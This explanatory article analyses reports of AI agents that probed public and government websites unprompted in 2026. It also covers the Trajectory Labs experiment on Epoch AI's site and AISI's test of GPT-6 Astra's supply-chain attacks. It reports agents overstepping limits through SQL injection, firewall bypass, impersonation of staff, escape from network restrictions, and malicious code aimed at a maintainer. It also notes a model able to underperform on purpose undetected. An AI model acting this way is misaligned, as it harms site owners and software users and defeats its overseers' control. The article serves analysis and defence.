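# What AI Agents' Failed Hacking Attempts Show About Their Offensive Cyber Capability

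## Failed attempts, capability and threat

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Companies use agents to look things up and write software, and security teams use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. An intrusion attempt is an action meant to gain access that a system's owner has not allowed, whether or not it works. In 2026, researchers found traces of intrusion attempts that agents had made on public websites during ordinary research tasks. The attempts were simple and appear to have failed.

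The meaning of such failures became a public question in September, when Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published two reports with the security company Corridor and others. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described attempts on a university library, a public data service and an Australian health statistics agency. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two "rudimentary and failed" attempts, on the US Department of Education and on Library and Archives Canada. As far as anyone can tell from the traces, nobody had instructed the agents to hack anything. They were looking for information such as school statistics and old divorce records.

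People read these reports in opposite ways because some focus on the technique, an old trick that did not work, and others on the setting, in which software turned to attack when nobody had asked it to. Jack Cable, a co-founder of Corridor and an author of both reports, had both reactions. He told Axios that the hacks were "quite limited, quite rudimentary", but that it was "quite concerning" that they happened at all, as Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*.

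Some of the disagreement is also about different events. In The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It's 'really scary' for cybersecurity* (2026), the quoted words in the headline come from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who was speaking of the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same article, Joel Pearson of the University of New South Wales calls an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal a "fairly minor security incident". Both men were discussing intrusions that succeeded, not failed attempts.

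### How an intrusion proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use, and an exploit is working code or input that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when somebody finds or uses it. Zero-days are valuable because no fix exists yet. The crude attempts of 2026 involved no zero-days, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents exploited one in July on their way to breaching Hugging Face.

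SQL injection is one of two older techniques in the September reports. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a website with a search form often builds its query by inserting the visitor's text into a prewritten command. In SQL injection, someone enters database commands in an input field or web address in the hope that the site will run them. For example, adding "or 1=1" to a search for one record can make the database return every record, because that condition is always true. The probe of the Department of Education's site took this form. A well-built site treats the whole input as a search term, finds no match and returns nothing.

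A web server keeps its public files in one folder, and a path traversal request contains directions for climbing out of that folder into others. It works when the server doesn't check whether the requested file is public. Defenders have understood both techniques for decades and know how to prevent them. Here, "crude" describes an intrusion attempt that uses only textbook techniques like these, with little adaptation to the target.

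Probes of this sort come early in an attack. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fourteen headings, from reconnaissance to impact. IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains that these headings represent the attacker's successive goals and correspond closely to the stages of an attack. *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for non-specialists from Highland Council, a Scottish local authority, uses a simpler scheme of four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. Five stages are convenient for judging agents.

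1. Reconnaissance. The attacker gathers information: what software runs the site, which pages exist, who works there. Much of it is hard to tell from ordinary browsing.
2. Probing. The attacker sends input that a normal visitor would not send and watches the reply. An error message that mentions the database is a hint; an empty page usually is not.
3. Exploitation. The attacker uses a flaw to get in, or to make the system hand something over.
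4. Moving further into the network. From the first machine the attacker looks around, steals passwords, gains higher permissions and reaches other machines. MITRE gives several headings to this stage, among them "lateral movement", which CyberArk, a security company, glosses as trying to "move through your environment".
5. Reaching the goal, which may be to copy data, alter it or put the system out of action.

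The attack chain is the whole sequence from first access to the final goal. A failed probe belongs to the second stage, or borders on the third if the same input would have extracted data immediately. In MITRE's scheme, "initial access" is the third of fourteen headings, so eleven more come after it. An observer can learn almost nothing from an unanswered probe about how the agent would have handled that later work.

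A failed probe can, however, be close to doing damage, because the length of the attack chain depends on the goal. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital must get through every stage. An agent that wants one table from a database may need only one successful injection, because the table sits directly behind the search form. Failure at this stage also does not mean the agent is incompetent. A probe tests whether a site has a particular flaw, and if the site doesn't have it, the probe will fail however skilled the attacker is.

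### Capability, propensity, opportunity and harm

A news report of an intrusion attempt tends to merge four things that need separate evidence.

Offensive cyber capability is what an agent can achieve against computer systems when somebody directs it to attack and gives it adequate tools and time. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists the skills involved: finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, moving between machines and chaining these steps together. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders better access to AI, defines capability more broadly as the ability to apply security knowledge and know-how to achieve a certain goal. Both definitions concern what an agent could do, so a stray probe by an agent that was answering a question about school counsellors shows only that it can write at least that probe, and it may be capable of more.

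Propensity is how often an agent tries something, such as an intrusion, when nobody asked for it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that evaluators have to measure capability and propensity separately. It also says that propensity depends on the conditions in which the agent works. When those conditions keep changing, as they do on the open internet, old measurements of propensity become outdated. The less a company knows about where its agent will operate, the more it has to rely on measuring capability.

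A propensity to attack does not imply malice. The agents in the summer's incidents may well have simply pursued the goals that people had set them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues, but an agent that attacks a website to serve an innocent goal still has a propensity to attack websites. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security, describes this case, in which neither the designers nor an outside attacker has told the agent to do anything offensive.

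Opportunity covers the agent's access, its tools and the weakness of the targets it can reach. The Infosecurity Magazine article argues that opportunity now matters more than how clever the model is, and that companies should control what a model can reach and with what permissions. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because opportunity is the only factor that website owners and agent operators can change quickly and without retraining a model.

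Harm is the damage that follows, and it can be slight even when everything else looks bad. In an example the UK government's AI Security Institute provided in July, agents in a cyber evaluation with the models' safety filters off directed attacks at real people and organisations outside the exercise. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) relates that the institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. The agents had been told to hack, but not to hack those targets, so the figure is weak evidence about agents doing a task such as looking up divorce records.

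A hypothetical agent shows how the four can differ. Its job is to fetch old rainfall figures from a regional weather office, and on one blocked page in a thousand it tries an SQL injection.

- The company swaps in a stronger model that could find unknown flaws if directed to, but which attacks blocked pages exactly as often and with the same textbook string. Capability has risen. The weather office's logs look the same as before.
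- The company keeps the old model and retrains it to give up less easily, and it now tries the injection on one blocked page in fifty. Propensity is up twentyfold, the agent has learned no new technique, and since the site is sound every attempt still fails.
- Nobody touches the agent, but the weather office installs a badly written search form. Opportunity has risen, and some injections now work. All they yield is rainfall figures that anyone could have had by telephone.
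- The weather office, with the bad form still in place, moves its staff records into the same database. The agent makes the same attempts with the same rate of success, and the harm is now real.

People who study AI risk worry most about the first change, but it would leave no trace in the logs, so a count of attempts would show only the second.

A rough sum puts the pieces back together. Over some period, the expected harm from unasked-for intrusions is

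expected harm = *N* × *r* × *s* × *d*

where *N* is the number of tasks that agents carry out, *r* the share of tasks in which an agent makes an attempt (propensity), *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds (which capability and opportunity settle between them) and *d* the average damage from a success. With ten million tasks, one attempt per hundred thousand tasks and one success per hundred attempts, the result is a hundred attempts and a single intrusion. Multiply any one factor by ten and the total grows tenfold. This is why crude attempts can matter without any gain in skill, provided that there are enough of them, and *N* is certainly large: AI companies and researchers are looking into tens of thousands of cases in which models overstepped the bounds of their tests, according to Sabin. The sum is only a first approximation, because the factors do not move independently (a more capable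 agent probably does more damage once inside) and because an average conceals the rare disaster.

It also leaves out deliberate misuse. When a criminal directs an agent to attack, the agent's own propensity hardly matters, because the person has already made that choice. The threat then depends on the agent's capability and on safeguards, such as the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring that stop a deployed model from helping. Pearson worried more about this kind of misuse. He expected criminals and hostile states to use openly available models at scale, with results much worse than a small leak of non-personal Medicare data. An unprompted, failed probe is weak evidence that this danger is either high or low.

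### Three readings of the failures

One interpretation is that the failures are early signs of growing capability. The best evidence for this in the September material is how the agents' behaviour changed over time. According to Cable and colleagues, agents may have used a link-scanning service merely to look things up in November 2025, were finding ways around access limits by March, and were attacking sites by May and June. The researchers say this is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs but does not prove it. Success in controlled tests has also risen, from roughly 10% to 50% on apprentice-level hacking tasks over two years, in figures that *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites. But the sequence might reflect a change in what agents tend to do rather than in what they can do. Many tutorials print the injection string that the agents used, and a much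 weaker model could have typed it. If capability is growing, later attempts should fit their targets more closely and work on sites where earlier ones failed.

Others hold that the attempts show a propensity to break rules but little about skill. Aybars Tuncdogan of King's College London argues in The Irish Times that this propensity would be troubling even at a low level of skill. Security planning assumes that the effort behind an attack is roughly in proportion to the value of its target, and an agent that breaches a government portal for one health statistic violates that assumption. Owners of public databases can therefore no longer assume that their data is too dull to attract an attack.

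Practitioners who run hacking agents professionally are less impressed. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the security startup Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking puzzle whose solution is a secret string. His team responded by adding guardrails and rules of engagement. Another practitioner in the article describes a "collective eye roll" at the AI laboratories' alarm. These remarks date from August, before the September reports, and concern agents whose job was to hack. But they suggest a way to test the second reading, by checking whether clear instructions stop the attempts.

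The third reading is that we can learn more from the failures about weak websites and careless deployment than about AI. Aviv Nahum of Above Security told SC Media, in *Was the Australia health portal incident a misconfiguration error?*, that the Medicare portal's own code had pointed visitors to an entrance that required no password, so the agent did not have to break in. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) similarly reports that experts blamed the summer's escapes on preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Nahum and most of the others in the SC Media article sell security products and benefit when websites are misconfigured, but that does not affect whether the point is true.

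This depends on the case. The agent got into the Medicare portal but, as far as anyone knows, not into the Department of Education's site, and a website that withstands an injection does not have that particular weakness. The failed attempts therefore give little support to the part of the third reading about weak websites. They bear mainly on the part about careless deployment, which concerns who sent agents onto the open internet, with what limits, and who was watching.

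More than one of these readings can be true at once. An agent might show high capability in directed tests and also be prone to trying simple tricks that reveal none of its skill. Choosing between the readings, even for a single incident, often requires records that outsiders lack. Arti Raman of the security company Portal26 said of the Medicare case that only the agent's activity logs would show whether it broke in or followed directions. At the time, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released them.

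## Establishing what an agent did

Outsiders can establish a good deal about what an agent did without its activity logs. An intrusion attempt over the web may leave records in three places. The company running the agent may have logged its instructions, its reasoning and the tools it used. The website's owner may have logged the requests and replies. If the agent sent its requests through another service, that service may have stored copies too. Cable and colleagues relied on public copies from two such services for the attempts they published in September 2026.

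### Where the traces came from

urlquery.net is a free service for checking suspicious links. A user submits a web address, the service opens it in a browser of its own, and then it posts a report of what the browser found. Arquivo.pt is a Portuguese web archive with a feature called ArchivePageNow, which saves a page on request. Both services fetch pages on a user's behalf, so an agent that cannot reach a site directly may be able to read it through them. The site's own log would then show a visit from a link scanner or a Portuguese archive, with no sign of the agent behind it.

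These copies include the full web address of each request. Many sites put the visitor's query in the address, so when an agent adds a database command to the query, an investigator can read the command word for word. The copies also show the time of each request to the second, and often the page the site returned. Cable and colleagues released data with both reports, so others can check their interpretation.

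### Five targets

The two reports cover five targets. The counts below for New Mexico and Data USA come from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, and the rest come from Cable and colleagues.

| Target | Dates in 2026 | What the agents were looking for | Attack requests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico, digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | 7 |
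| Data USA, a public data service | 28 May | US education data | 12 |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records, 1905–1911 | 13, among 899 requests |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | School statistics | 1, among more than 200,000 requests |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical data | "a low number" |

Excluding Australia, that makes 33 attack requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that at New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian institute, the agents first asked for the data in the ordinary way and started probing only when they got errors. The New Mexico probes included SQL injection and path traversal. Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* reports that in Canada the agents also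 tried cross-site scripting, which plants code that will run in a visitor's browser. They also tried to switch on a debugging mode there, which makes a site display internal details meant for its developers.

The attempt on the Department of Education is the easiest to follow because the archive's timestamps show the order of events. The agents were querying an API, an address that returns raw data to programs, and each request included a number for the state they wanted. At 11:25:23 on 17 June they asked for state 0. Over the next ten seconds they tried −1, 99, 999, "1,2" and a blank. About twenty seconds later they tried three more ways of asking for states 1 and 2 together, and at 11:26:00 they asked for state "1 OR 1=1".

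Cable and colleagues say that the purpose of the odd inputs is unclear without the agents' reasoning, though "1,2" may have been a test for SQL injection. Several of the inputs could also have a fairly innocent explanation. An agent that has to compare four states would save time by fetching them together, and programs commonly use commas, brackets and repeated parameters to request more than one item. If that was the aim, the injection was another way to request every state at once. It was still an intrusion attempt, because the added text only works if the site runs it as a command. But the 37 seconds of requests don't show whether the agent set out to find a vulnerability or started by guessing the query format and ended up attacking the database.

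The Australian case raises the different problem of what to count as failure. A firewall run by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, blocked the agents' first requests for the file and their attempts to exploit a weakness. The agents then fetched the file from the institute's pre-production server, which hosts a version of the site for testing changes before they go live. Cable and colleagues found no evidence that any exploit had worked, and the file was public anyway. "Failed hacking attempt" is therefore accurate, but it leaves out the more worrying fact that the agents completed their task by going around a control meant to keep automated visitors out.

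Press accounts of the Canadian case are worth checking against the original report. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* dates the earlier attempt to 8 May, but Cable and colleagues give 28 May. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) says the attempted hacks "involved 899 search queries", which a hurried reader could mistake for 899 attacks. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* says the agents were "in search of private information", but Cable and colleagues describe the data the agents sought as publicly available.

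### What the owners have confirmed

Cable and colleagues told the Department of Education about the attempt on 25 September, and a spokesperson later said that the department had observed no impact on its services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said on 29 September that there was "no indication that government systems have been compromised at this time". The Centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. Help Net Security and Mint report only the researchers' own finding about New Mexico and Data USA, that they saw no evidence of success.

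These statements are narrower than they may seem. A website can return an entire table without slowing down, so "no impact on services" does not quite settle whether the injection returned anything extra. "No indication" also depends on how thoroughly someone looked. According to a diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, if a maliciously crafted address works, the firewall lets it through and the server sends back its normal code for success, so people are much less likely to notice it than a blocked attack, which sets off alarms. To confirm that an attack failed, the website's owner therefore has to find the particular request in the logs and check what the server sent back.

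The second piece of evidence in the Canadian case is TechRadar's report that the probes apparently returned empty pages, which is what a secure site would return. This agrees with the Cyber Centre's statement, and the two together make it quite likely that these 13 requests failed.

### Who sent the requests, and why

There is stronger evidence for the task behind the requests than for who wrote them. DeepSearchQA is a public benchmark from Google, with questions that test how well an agent finds information on the web. Question dsqa_250 asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018, and it names the Department of Education site as the source. The agents' requests match that question closely. They contained the site's codes for the 2017–2018 school year, for victims of race-based bullying,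 and for South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia. Someone looking up American school data for another reason might have used one of these codes by chance, but is very unlikely to have used all of them.

The match shows which questions the agents were trying to answer. Probably nobody had given them a hacking task, since a developer would use this benchmark to grade how well an agent retrieves facts. The match does not identify the developer, because anyone can download the questions.

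As a further clue, Cable and colleagues report that more than 10,000 of the requests included a tag beginning with "oai", and that 99.6% of these used some combination of the codes for year, measure and state. In the example they link to, the digits after "oai" give the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, a standard computer format. That time is 08:03:28 on 17 June, 17 seconds before the archive's time stamp. So a program probably wrote the tag as it prepared the request, perhaps to make each address unique and force the archive to fetch a fresh copy.

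The letters "OAI" look like an abbreviation of OpenAI, but they are weak evidence by themselves. Anyone can type them, and librarians have long used OAI to mean the Open Archives Initiative, which sets standards for sharing catalogue records. According to TechRadar, an agent tried to register for access to US Bureau of Economic Analysis data under the name "OpenAI Research". That name is also weak evidence by itself, since anyone can type it. Such labels are more persuasive when other evidence points the same way.

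The firmest attribution is to a swarm of agents that OpenAI has confirmed was its own. In May and June, the swarm took over a German-language programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used its pages to discuss ways past restrictions. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to this swarm because the targets, tactics and timing match. For example, agents packed small programs into the web addresses they submitted to urlquery.net, and in thousands of these requests they tried to get data from many of the same sources as the wiki swarm. That traffic collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The researchers do not claim the same direct link for New Mexico.

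They are even more cautious about Canada, where they "do not confidently attribute" the attempts to OpenAI. The attempts are similar in that the agents used Arquivo.pt, sought narrow, obscure information, and probed for weaknesses at around the same time. But the caution seems right, because similar tactics are the weakest of these grounds for attribution. Two companies that train agents to answer the same kind of question could easily produce agents that behave alike, and Riehl (2026), in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt*, notes that Google, Anthropic and Meta have also reported cyberattacks by agents running on their models. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was looking into the reports and had contacted Canadian officials, without confirming or denying that its agents were responsible.

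According to Khaama Press, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with several other American sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and said it had found no evidence that the agents reached non-public information or compromised the systems. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents also made the requests to the Department of Education, but does not confirm it.

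### What the traces leave out

The largest gap in an outsider's evidence is the reasoning behind the requests. Today's agents usually write out some of their thinking before they act, and the company running them can often read it, but an outsider sees only the requests. A request containing "1 OR 1=1" looks the same whether the agent planned an attack, copied a trick from a tutorial without much thought, or believed it had permission to test the site. These possibilities differ greatly as evidence of the agent's propensity to attack.

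Registered users of urlquery.net can make their scans private, which keeps them out of the public data. On 14 June, agents used the service's browser to open a disposable email inbox and then tried to register an account, Help Net Security reports. If the registration worked, or if agents had other accounts, some of their activity would be missing from the public data, and it might well include the more interesting requests. The count of 33 attack requests is therefore a minimum.

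Agents can also reach a site by routes that bypass both services, and Cable and colleagues say they cannot rule out successes through private scans or other means. On the day of their first report, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare statistics portal in June. That intrusion was not among the three attempts the researchers had found. Their reports therefore do not show that agents' attacks usually fail, because the failures come from the records they had, and at least one attack succeeded elsewhere in the same month.

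### Telling agents from ordinary hostile traffic

Any public website receives attack requests all the time. Most come from automated scanners, which are programs that try known weaknesses on one site after another. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says in its *Statement on People's Republic of China reconnaissance of Canadian systems* that it observes reconnaissance scanning "on a near-constant basis". Riehl quotes CSE as saying after the attempt on Library and Archives Canada that such requests are an "ongoing feature of the online environment" and do not by themselves indicate a successful incident.

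Canada's Cyber Centre blocked an average of 6.6 billion potentially malicious actions a day in 2023–24, "ranging from routine scans to sophisticated intrusion attempts", according to a Canadian government statement on openparliament.ca. That is the most recent daily average that is easy to find. The average for the year to March 2023 was 6.3 billion, according to CTV News' *Canada's cyberspy agency conducting more foreign operations*. The agents' thirteen probes amount to about two for every billion actions the centre blocks in a day. This comparison is loose, because an "action" need not be a web request and CSE does not publish separate figures for attempts on websites, but no plausible adjustment would make the probes a noticeable share of the total.

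Very few of these actions lead to anything that needs a human response. The centre responded to 1,528 cyber security incidents at federal institutions in 2025–26, or about four a day, according to the Communications Security Establishment's annual report.

Even the volume of the agents' traffic was unremarkable for Library and Archives Canada. In an earlier notice, *Technical strain affecting our search tools*, the archive blamed outages on bots that were collecting its data "sometimes hundreds of times per minute". At that rate, the agents' 899 requests would have taken less than ten minutes.

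So the agents' attacks hardly matter as a load on government websites. They are of interest because the agents seem to have started probing without being told to, whereas a scanner probes sites because somebody has set it to do so. That makes it important to tell agents from scanners, and several signs can help.

A scanner generally tries a fixed list of attacks on many unrelated sites. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describes a scanner called Swiss Army Suite, which attackers had used on the company's customers and on various other websites. An agent on a research task tends to request material on one narrow subject, and most of its requests are ordinary. Of the 899 requests in Canada, 886 contained no attack, and a scanner would have no reason to look for divorce records from 1905. The attacks are also few and come after a setback. An agent may also change its whole approach when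 it gets stuck. Cable and colleagues describe an agent that was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March. It first made a plain request, then used a tool that turns pages into text, and finally wrote its own program into the web address.

None of these signs is conclusive. A person with a homemade script might also request old records and try an injection out of frustration. The requests match no known scanner, but that is weak evidence of an agent, because Swiss Army Suite did not match one either when Palo Alto Networks first noticed its traffic. The Department of Education case is stronger than the Canadian one, partly because its requests match a benchmark question for AI agents. A human genealogist might well want Canadian divorce records, but few people would send 200,000 requests in a day about school counsellors and bullying in exactly the four states the question covers.

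### A checklist for the next report

Eight facts are worth establishing before interpreting an attempt. The company running the agent normally has the first five, and the target's owner is best placed to supply the other three.

1. The task. An SQL injection may be the expected opening move in a security exercise, but it is not an expected part of looking up school statistics. For the Department of Education, outsiders can infer the task with some confidence. For Library and Archives Canada they know only the subject of the search.
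2. The instructions. Did anyone tell the agent which sites were off limits, or forbid it to probe for weaknesses? An agent that breaks an explicit rule gives stronger evidence of a propensity to attack than one that had no rule to break. The public traces contain no instructions for any of the five attempts.
3. The model. It matters which version was running, and whether it was a finished product or still in training. Even if the "oai" tag is genuine, it points to a company and not to a model.
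4. The tools. An agent that can only submit web addresses to an archive cannot use most of an attacker's software, so its attempts will look simple however skilled the model is.
5. The safeguards. If refusal training and monitoring were on, an attack means that they failed. If the developer had switched them off for a test, the same attack is weaker evidence about the products that people use.
6. The target. An investigator needs to know who owns it, how well they had defended it, and whether the data behind it was public.
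7. The number of tries. Attack requests and ordinary requests need separate counts, with the dates and, if possible, the number of agents. One injection in 200,000 requests and 13 in 899 are very different rates, and neither includes requests that took another route.
8. The outcome, as confirmed by the target's owner. The most useful confirmation refers to the particular request and to what the server returned. Whether the agent obtained the data in some other way is a separate question, and in the Australian case it did.

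## Why a capable agent can fail crudely

An investigator who has established all eight facts still has to explain why the attempt failed. The agent may have lacked skill, but it may also have made little effort, lacked tools, run into safeguards, picked a secure target or pursued an impossible goal. Any of these causes can produce the same server log entry. Someone usually has to repeat the task with one condition changed, and see whether the attempt improves, to tell them apart.

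### Six causes of a crude failure

An agent that lacks skill will keep failing when conditions improve. Suppose a developer directs an agent to attack a practice site, gives it good tools and a day to work, and plants a flaw slightly harder to exploit than the textbook kind. If the agent keeps sending the same string from a tutorial, or misreads an error message that reveals which database the site uses, it probably lacks skill. Without a test like that, crude technique is poor evidence of low skill, because experts often start with simple tricks too.

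Low effort looks much the same from outside. The agents querying the US Department of Education wanted figures on school counsellors, and the injection was one quick guess among more than 200,000 requests. A guess like that doesn't show whether they could carry out a more difficult attack. An agent's effort is clearer from how it responds to a promising result. If a probe returns a database error and the agent spends the next hour adapting its input to that error, it is making an effort. If it drops the lead, either it wasn't pursuing the attack seriously or it didn't see that the error was useful, and its written reasoning would often show which.

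An agent may also make crude attempts because it lacks the tools for anything better, as when it can only submit addresses to an archive. To check this, a developer can give the same model the same target and a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with standard security tools and is commonly provided in hacking tests. If the attempts become more sophisticated, the earlier ones were crude because the agent lacked tools.

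Safeguards can lower the quality of an attack without preventing it. A classifier that blocks working exploit code may let a textbook injection string through, so only the crude part of the agent's effort reaches the website. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refused at launch to create proof-of-concept exploits. An agent running on a model like that could be far more skilled than its attacks suggest. The company's logs would contain refusals or blocked steps between the requests, and a closed test with the safeguards off would show how much they had limited the agent.

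Even a capable agent's simple probes fail against a secure target, though they can succeed against a weak one. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies in May by guessing passwords and looking them up in a public list, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Guessing a password takes no more skill than adding "or 1=1" to a search. An investigator can test whether the target explains a failure by running the same agent against a similar site with a known flaw.

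Some tasks are impossible for anyone, because the file doesn't exist or the question has no answer. A task is impossible in this sense if even a person with full access to the target couldn't complete it. An agent that keeps trying will run out of proper methods and may then try improper ones, which also fail. But an impossible task does not by itself make an agent's attacks crude. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the message board that OpenAI's agents used around the time of the Hugging Face intrusion, and found that the first message asked for help with an impossible hacking task.

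An agent could also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to, but the traces from public websites show no sign of deliberate failure.

### The attempts on Epoch AI's website

Several of these causes came together in October 2026, when agents in an experiment by Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, targeted the website of Epoch AI. Epoch is a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Trajectory Labs wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, it asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that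 the protections built into the model's API were on.

On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live site for administrators' credentials and private logs of FrontierMath evaluations. (Punto Informatico reports 80 agents in the experiment, which would fit if only half of them targeted the site that day.) Epoch noticed and opened a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages through it and made 36,411 requests, more than three a second, to a decoy address Epoch had planted. In some messages they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or reviewers interested in the benchmark data. A later investigation also found SQL injection and more than 200 attempts to open the evaluation logs.

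Trajectory Labs discovered this by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. By 23 October, some agents had worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the real site. When Trajectory Labs tightened the network restrictions, agents found other routes. They also set up a message board, where they exchanged techniques. From 26 October, Epoch took part in further runs, knowing that the agents would have internet access, and its decoy received more than 65,000 requests. Agents also carried out new injections and impersonations.

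GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November. The company says it never told the agents to break in or impersonate anyone. It admits it should have got Epoch's permission first and had more protections in place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*.

The attacks on the live site were crude. SQL injection and asking an organisation's staff for secrets under a false name are both old tricks. But other agents in the same experiment repeatedly got around network restrictions, which took some ingenuity, so a general lack of ability is a poor explanation for the crude attacks. Safeguards are also a poor explanation, since the API's protections did not stop agents from attacking.

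The best evidence about the target comes from a deliberately vulnerable version of the site. There, one agent shared a way past the restrictions, and another used it to obtain credentials and complete the task. TecnoAndroid describes no comparable success on the live site, where the material an agent retrieved was public. Agents that had achieved little against the real site could evidently exploit a weak one.

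The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a weaker target. An agent on the vulnerable copy could finish its task, which apparently wasn't possible against the stronger target, and the successful agent also had help from another. The theft of the credentials shows a minimum level of ability, but that minimum may be low, because we don't know how hard the planted flaw was to exploit.

Only Trajectory Labs has identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Epoch says it did not verify this independently. The identification is probably right, since Trajectory Labs is likely to know which model it was running.

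The incident is limited evidence of how likely agents are to attack, because few users ask for something that doesn't exist and then forbid the agent to stop looking. Trajectory Labs showed that agents will attack a real organisation under that kind of pressure, but not how often they would do so under less pressure.

### Measuring propensity separately

Measuring propensity takes many runs under fixed conditions and a clear rule for what counts as an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built such a test after agents in one of its own evaluations attacked outside targets in July. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works.

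Each scenario places the tested model partway through a hacking challenge that is going badly. In most scenarios, the model starts from a summary of earlier work, like those agents use to continue a task that has outgrown their working memory. One summary covers more than nineteen hours of failed attempts on a service that checks every file's digital signature before reading it. The instructions list the machines that are in scope. Internet access appears to be on by accident, and nobody suggests using it for an attack. Another language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulates the replies of all the computers and people involved. AISI wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a model, ran each five times with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the classifiers that would normally block attacks.

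AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target uses and waits for the target to install it. Here the software was an open-source project outside the challenge, so an attack could have harmed all its other users if the project had been real. In a typical run, the model researched the project's maintainer, wrote and tested malicious code, created a fake identity, tried to win the maintainer over, and then submitted the code.

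GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never reached it. Souly and colleagues count every run in which the model tried to deliver the code, even if the simulated maintainer blocked it, so the article slightly overstates the results by calling these completed attacks.

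These percentages look like a measure of willingness, but they depend on skill as well. The share of runs that reach the last stage is

share = *w* × *k*

where *w* is the share of runs in which the model sets out on an attack and *k* is the share of those in which it gets as far as delivering the code. Many runs ended at the fake identity, because the model kept failing a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, or couldn't get a disposable email address. A less able model would get stuck there more often even if it was just as willing.

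As a hypothetical example, if both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of those runs and Sol in just under 16%, their overall success rates would be 29.2% and 6.3%, and the entire gap would come from skill. If they were equally skilled, Astra would have to be between four and five times as willing to attack to produce the same gap. Skill and willingness probably both contribute. Astra is certainly the better hacker: Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it solved the range in every completed run, while Sol solved it in none. Counting every run in which a model began to prepare an attack, however far it got, would measure willingness more directly. Both models' success rates may also be too low, because some runs used up their budget early.

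Another part of the study separates willingness from skill much better. AISI took the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added sentence can't have made Astra a worse hacker, so the drop must come from what it was willing to do. Astra's requests for permission fit this explanation. In the same scenarios without the added sentence, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs and always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval.

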